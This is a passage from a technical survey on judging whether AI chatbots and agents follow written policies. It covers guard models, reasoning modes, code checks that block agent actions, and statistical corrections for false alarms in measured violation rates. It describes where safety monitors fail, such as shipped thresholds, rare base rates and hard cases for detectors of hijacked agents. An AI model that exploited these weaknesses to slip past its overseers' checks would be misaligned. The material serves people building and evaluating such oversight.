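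Smaller models may generalize less well to new policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 86.3% accurate on familiar kinds of policy and about 16 points less accurate on new ones. The 3-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell further, from 86.6% to 61.1%. This may also be a problem for entailment encoders, which are several times smaller still.

A model could also get both verdicts right on many of these pairs by learning which policies are strict and answering "violation" for those, without examining how the policy applies to the image. A developer can block this shortcut with the crossed design.

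### Reasoning before the verdict

Llama 3.1 8B went from chance to solving most of the crossed test when it reasoned before answering, but reasoning makes a judge slower. SingGuard took 7.28 seconds per example with written reasoning and 0.43 seconds without it, and the reasoning raised its accuracy on changed policies only from 72.0% to 74.2%.

Bai and colleagues found a good compromise in a hybrid mode. The model first chooses "safe" or "unsafe", and the software computes its confidence as the probability of the chosen word divided by the combined probability of both words. The model checks the rules one by one only if that confidence is too low. This mode scored 73.8% in an average of 0.67 seconds, which kept most of the benefit of always checking the rules in a small fraction of the time.

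#### Reasoning without words

Li and colleagues designed the guard model LPG to reason without writing out its steps. When an ordinary LLM reasons, it chooses a word at each step, and that word becomes part of its next input. LPG instead passes its internal vector through a small learned transformation and uses the result as the next input. It takes four such steps to work out what the user is trying to do and six to work out which rules apply, then writes its verdict.

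Text can't directly serve as the target for these internal steps, so LPG learned from a teacher model that had been trained to write its reasoning in full. LPG learned to match the teacher's internal vectors at the start of the verdict and at the end of each stage, and to make its own vectors informative enough to reconstruct a summary of the teacher's reasoning. Matching the teacher at the start of the verdict mattered most, since removing that part of the training lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points.

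Li and colleagues tested the design on a harder version of DynaBench, in which they shuffled the rules and removed the violated rule from some cases. LPG scored 68.1% with no internal steps and 72.2% with ten, taking 0.87 seconds. Written reasoning scored 73.1% but took nearly five times as long. On this evidence, internal steps provide most of the benefit of written reasoning.

In the headline comparison, LPG averaged 84.5% over two benchmarks in 0.75 seconds, while Qwen3-4B with written reasoning averaged 71.1% in 8.4 seconds. But LPG had trained on data from both benchmarks, and most of its lead comes from its 96.9% on one of them. On DynaBench, the harder benchmark, the guard model DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%, almost the same as LPG.

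#### When reasoning doesn't help

Song and colleagues also trained versions of PolicyShiftGuard to reason before answering. The 7B version's average F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.77 for the version that answered directly. But reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, which they had not trained, from 54.7% to 63.2% on new policies, though it took 13 seconds per image instead of about a tenth of a second. In the contract test, step-by-step reasoning made no real difference to GPT-4.1's performance.

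No single explanation fits these results. Reasoning may help most when the rule is precise and the judge has to combine several facts, as in the crossed test, but it can't supply a standard that a vague guideline leaves out. Reasoning may also help less when the judge was trained directly on matched pairs.

### Quoting the rule and steering the model

A simpler method is to make the judge quote the most relevant clause before giving its verdict. When Sadhu and colleagues tried this, none of the five models improved significantly. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate on cases where changing the rule had never altered Llama 3.3 70B's verdict. Quoting was no more helpful on cases where changing the rule had altered Llama's verdict at least twice.

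The test doesn't isolate the effect of quoting, because the new prompt also contained the whole rule instead of only its opening. The longer text could have helped some models and hurt others. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that quoting a clause makes a judge apply it better.

Sadhu and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers, called activations, while it runs. They took the direction that separates compliant cases from violations in the activations of two Llama models, and added or subtracted some of it. No setting significantly improved accuracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest steering toward "violation" lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 73.3% on the cases where its verdict had been sensitive to the rule.

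The method may have failed because it adds the same amount to every case, whatever the rule. This works much like moving a threshold. It can make a judge stricter or more lenient, but it gives the judge no new information about how the rule applies.

### Turning exact rules into code

For some rules, software can check an agent's actions directly. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, had an LLM turn written policies into small programs that run alongside an agent. One rule for a shop requires refunds for canceled orders to go back to the original payment source. Its program works as follows:

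1. The agent tries to cancel an order, which triggers the program before the cancellation takes effect.
2. The software reads the order number and refund destination from the agent's command, and a language model finds the payment source in the record of the conversation.
3. The program compares the destination with the source.
4. If they differ, it blocks the action and tells the agent why. If a value is missing, it returns "unknown".

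The test used Qwen3-30B as the agent on simulated telecom support tasks. The score measures whether the agent did the task correctly, so it reflects more than compliance.

| Checks in use | Task score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| From the policy | 42.1% |
| From the policy and past runs | 71.1% |
| From the policy, past runs and the user's request | 87.7% |

The policy alone accounts for only ten points of the improvement. Bhat and colleagues wrote more checks after studying a small number of the agent's runs, so part of the larger gain may be specific to this benchmark. The last set uses a small language model to predict which actions the request calls for. This is closer to checking that the agent finishes the job than to enforcing a policy.

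#### Where translation errors enter

Code applies a rule the same way every time, but the rule in the code may not be the one the operator intended. Errors can enter in several places:

- **The policy is incomplete.** The telecom policy allowed the agent to add "at most 2GB" of data, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. A faithful translation would have approved the wrong amount.
- **The rule is vague.** A safety benchmark warns against "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information". The programs had to turn this into a definite test, and they blocked some harmless actions.
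- **The software extracts the wrong value.** This was rare with agents, whose commands have a fixed format. The researchers found no such errors in about 14,600 commands. Ordinary conversation would probably be harder.
- **The code can't express part of the rule.** The system in which Habib and colleagues enforced their access rules can't check conditions such as "after registration closes". Without a workaround, it would have granted 98 of 715 permissions at times when the policy didn't.

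A formal proof can show that a program matches a formal specification of the policy, but not that the specification matches the written policy, so a person still has to compare those two. In another version of *interwhen*, an LLM wrote the specification, the program, and a proof in Lean that they matched. The agent scored 83.8% with these programs, close to the 87.7% it reached with programs that people had checked by hand.

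### What a small entailment model can use

Splitting rules into questions suits an entailment model best because each question can become a short, factual hypothesis. Goldzycher and Schneider's extra hypotheses for hate speech are a simple version of this. In the contract example, one hypothesis would be "Written information needs a confidentiality label to count". The formula depends only on whether the agreement contains that requirement, so neutral and contradiction would both mean "no".

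Malik and colleagues didn't test a model this small, but the smallest LLM they used to answer the questions, Qwen3-8B, reached an F1 of 0.62, well above the 0.42 that GPT-4.1 reached with direct prompting. An encoder would also be fast. At CrossingGuard Large's speed of 361 pairs a second, it could check one short passage against all 95 guidelines in about 1.3 seconds if each guideline needed five questions. The operator would still need a reliable way to find the right passage in a long document.

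Training on matched pairs should also be possible, because the penalty requires only a score for each input. For a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen, a developer could pair "The response recommends a dose" with "The response does not recommend a dose" and train the encoder to separate their entailment scores. This would add no computation when the model is run. It is unclear whether it would help with rules outside the training data, because the 3-billion-parameter image model lost so much accuracy on new policies.

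Adding reasoning means replacing the encoder with a language model, at least for some cases, because an encoder can't write out intermediate steps and LPG's internal steps depend on a 4-billion-parameter language model. An operator could copy SingGuard's hybrid mode by letting an encoder decide the clear cases and sending the rest to an LLM. This works only if the encoder's confidence reliably reflects its accuracy, since a case where shared words make it confidently wrong would never reach the LLM.

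Code also replaces the encoder when the relevant facts are already in a database or an agent's commands. Some rules need both. If a shop allows refunds within 30 days for unopened items, code can compare the dates while the encoder checks whether the conversation supports the statement "The customer says the item is unopened."

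## How should a compliance rate from an imperfect judge be read?

A reported violation rate depends on both the AI system's behavior and the judge's errors. When violations are rare, most of the reported ones can be false alarms. An operator can correct the rate using a sample of human-labeled responses, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on that sample as on the rest. The arithmetic below applies to any judge, including an entailment model, but the experiments used LLM judges, guard models and other classifiers.

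### Rare violations and false alarms

Three measures describe a judge's errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of compliant responses that it passes. The compliant responses it flags are false alarms.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are violations.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 responses and 1% of them break a rule. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

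| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant responses | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All responses | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge's reported violation rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. Only 90 of the 585 violations it reports are real, a precision of 15%. About 95% of its verdicts are still correct, so the problem does not show up in its overall accuracy.

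Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of responses that break the rule. If 20% of responses broke it, the same judge would report a violation rate of 22%, and its precision would be 82%. At a base rate of one third, its false alarms and missed violations would cancel out, and above that it would report too few violations.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, calculates how selective a classifier must be for most of its flags to be correct. At a base rate of 1%, it must be more than 99 times as likely to flag a violation as a compliant case. The judge in the example is only 18 times as likely (0.90 / 0.05). To reach that threshold with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 0.991.

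The problem gets worse as violations get rarer. At Pinterest, an LLM labels a daily sample of the content that users view. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe this system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are of violating content, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of detections false. So they tune their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, and treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until people have checked it.

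### Correcting the rate

Let θ be the true violation rate and p the rate the judge reports. The flagged responses are a mix of real violations and false alarms, so

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, the true rate.

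The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from human-labeled responses. In simulations with 200 such labels, the paper's 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

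The denominator, Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates violations from compliant responses. A judge that flags both equally often has a J of 0, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other numbers.

#### When the error rates come from different data

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the violation rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But both can change with the material being judged. Suppose an operator measured the judge's specificity as 0.95 on an old chatbot, and a new chatbot repeats more of the user's request when it refuses. If that lowers specificity to 0.94, the measured violation rate is 6.84% and the formula returns 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. If specificity had instead risen to 0.96, the formula would return −0.2%,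 which is impossible.

A judge's specificity can differ by much more than one percentage point between kinds of compliant material. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless records but 39% of harder ones. A specificity measured on easy cases would therefore be far too high for a system that produces many hard ones.

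The best protection is to measure the judge's error rates on a random sample of the responses being judged. Pinterest does this, drawing its validation sample by the same method as its daily sample. Dobi and colleagues leave the published rate uncorrected while errors are small, and apply the correction formula once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot example, the false alarm rate is 5% and the measured rate is 5.85%, so the correction is essential.

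### How much human labeling is enough?

The corrected rate is uncertain because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the judge checks n responses, and people have labeled m₀ compliant responses and m₁ violations, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the term with n, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out. In the example, with 2,000 randomly chosen human labels, the interval is 1% plus or minus 1.25 percentage points. Unlimited verdicts from the judge would only reduce the margin to about 1.1 points.

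Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It starts from the violation rate that people found in their sample, then adjusts it by comparing the judge's rates:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the human sample)

The weight λ is larger when the judge's verdicts track the human labels closely. Suppose people find violations in 1.1% of their sample, while the judge flags 6.1% of that sample and 5.85% of the other responses. Because the judge flags more of the sample, the sample probably contained slightly more violations than usual. A weight of about 0.13 suits this judge and lowers the estimate from 1.1% to 1.07%.

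*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference gives narrower intervals than the correction formula in large samples. The next table applies the published formulas to the example, with 2,000 human labels and 10,000 other responses. It gives the margin on either side of the estimate, in percentage points.

| Method | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.999 |
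|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| Human labels alone | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The margins are rough because 2,000 responses contain only about 20 violations. Still, at a specificity of 0.95, an operator would do better with the human labels alone than with the correction formula. The judge is worth using when false alarms are rare enough.

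Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbots. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. One advantage of the correction formula is that it allows the labeled sample to have a different violation rate from the rest of the data, which would bias prediction-powered inference.

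#### Showing that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes an operator only needs to show that the violation rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the rate the judge would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty to get a cutoff. For a limit of 2%, the judge in the example would report 6.7%, and the margin lowers the cutoff to 5.78%. The chatbot's reported rate of 5.85% is just above the cutoff, so it fails the test even though its true rate is half the limit.

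If the operator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 6.29% and the chatbot would pass. Feng and colleagues found this kind of loss in every practical method they tested. Here too, the 2,000 human labels would have been enough on their own, because about 20 violations in 2,000 responses is well below 2%.

### Errors across many rules

False alarms add up over a policy with many rules. If each of k independent checks wrongly flags a share f of compliant responses, the share with at least one false alarm is

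1 − (1 − f)^k

If a judge wrongly flags a compliant response 2% of the time on each of 20 rules, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 33% of fully compliant responses for at least one violation. Keeping that total at 5% would require an error rate of about 0.26% per rule. So a chatbot's reported violation rate can rise just because its operator split the policy into more rules.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) measured this effect on synthetic actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or sending messages. The judges were mostly decision models such as Jev, which return probabilities instead of text. With one-sentence rules, the eight leading models had false alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.7% per rule. Across 23 rules, they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

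If the errors had been independent, they would have interrupted roughly 24% to 47% of actions. Some false alarms probably fell on the same actions, so fewer actions were affected. The per-rule rates also include actions that broke some other rule, which may be more likely to be wrongly flagged than completely harmless ones. The independence formula is therefore useful as a warning, but an operator should count interrupted responses directly.

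Clearer rules made Jev much more accurate. When Beno added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, Jev flagged 98.2% of rule violations instead of 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions instead of 30.6%. On scenarios written later, interruptions of harmless actions fell from 25% to 6.7%, but there were only 60 such actions. Beno's company makes the product that uses these models, but the comparison used the same models and actions and changed only the rules' text.

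### Thresholds and calibration

Raising a judge's threshold improves specificity but lowers sensitivity. AUROC measures only how well the judge's scores rank cases, so it can be high even when no threshold works well. The detector of hijacked agents that did worse on harder records had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of records were attacks, a threshold meant to catch 80% of them would produce about 12 false alerts for every true one.

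A judge is calibrated if about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are violations, and likewise for other scores. Developers can improve calibration by using labeled cases to fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. But the result depends on the share of violations among those cases. If half of them are violations, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds of a violation are 9 to 1. If only 1% of live responses are violations, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

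#### Guard models at their shipped thresholds

Sadhu and colleagues found that thresholds set for general safety can fail badly on regulatory rules. They tested guard models on the OmniCompliance enforcement cases, half of which are violations. At their default thresholds, the guards caught 8% to 22% of violations according to the paper's summary, though two caught only 6% in the detailed results.

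They then chose new thresholds for each regulatory domain, using either ten pairs of labeled cases or all the labeled cases available for the purpose.

| Guard model | AUROC | F1, shipped threshold | F1, ten pairs | F1, all available cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.908 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.875 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| HarmBench classifier 7B | 0.735 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
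| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.749 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Recalibration clearly helped Qwen3Guard. The gains for the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard are less impressive than they look, because a judge that flagged every case would have an F1 of 0.67 on this data. A new threshold can make a judge flag more cases, but it can't make the judge better at ranking them.

Sadhu and colleagues tested whether a threshold set in one domain works in others, but only for their activation probe, not for the guards. The probe's ranking carried over well, with an average AUROC of 0.943 in a new domain and 0.952 in the original. The threshold was less dependable. When they set it to give a 5% false alarm rate in one domain, the median rate in other domains was 7%, but in the worst one in twenty pairings it was at least 26% to 31%. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies also grew,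 from 0.023 to 0.156.

An entailment model would probably need a separate threshold for each hypothesis as well as each domain, because small changes in wording can shift its scores so much.

### The accuracy each use requires

#### Comparing two models

A fair comparison of two models depends mainly on the judge having the same error rates on both. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, the reported difference is J times the true difference, so the safer model still looks safer. In the example, true rates of 1% and 3% would be reported as 5.85% and 7.55%. But if specificity were 0.97 on the less safe model's responses, that model's reported rate would be 5.61%, and it would look safer than the other.

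Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with biology exam questions instead of policy rules. An LLM judge marked answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

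The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so no shared correction could be right for both. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

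#### Ranking cases for human review

Review can tolerate many false alarms. In the example, reviewers who check every flagged response find one violation per 6.5 responses, compared with one per 100 if they pick responses at random. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) argues that sensitivity matters most here, because people can dismiss false alarms but never see the violations that the judge missed.

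Sensitivity is also the hardest measure to estimate when violations are rare. At a base rate of 1%, people would have to label about 10,000 random responses to find 100 violations. Pinterest reduces this work by sampling content with high risk scores more often and weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. Every item has some chance of selection, so the sample can still include violations with low risk scores.

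#### Blocking a response

Blocking needs the highest specificity, because nobody checks a false alarm before it affects a user. The judge in the example would block 495 good responses to stop 90 bad ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If letting a violation through is 19 times as harmful as blocking a good response, the operator should block whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 5%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Either threshold makes sense only if the probabilities are calibrated for the live base rate.

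An operator could require two judges to agree before blocking anything. If two judges like the one in the example made independent errors, they would wrongly block about 25 responses instead of 495 and still stop 81 of the 100 violations. But LLM judges often make the same mistakes, as Li and colleagues' panel of 32 did, so a second judge may remove far fewer false alarms than that.
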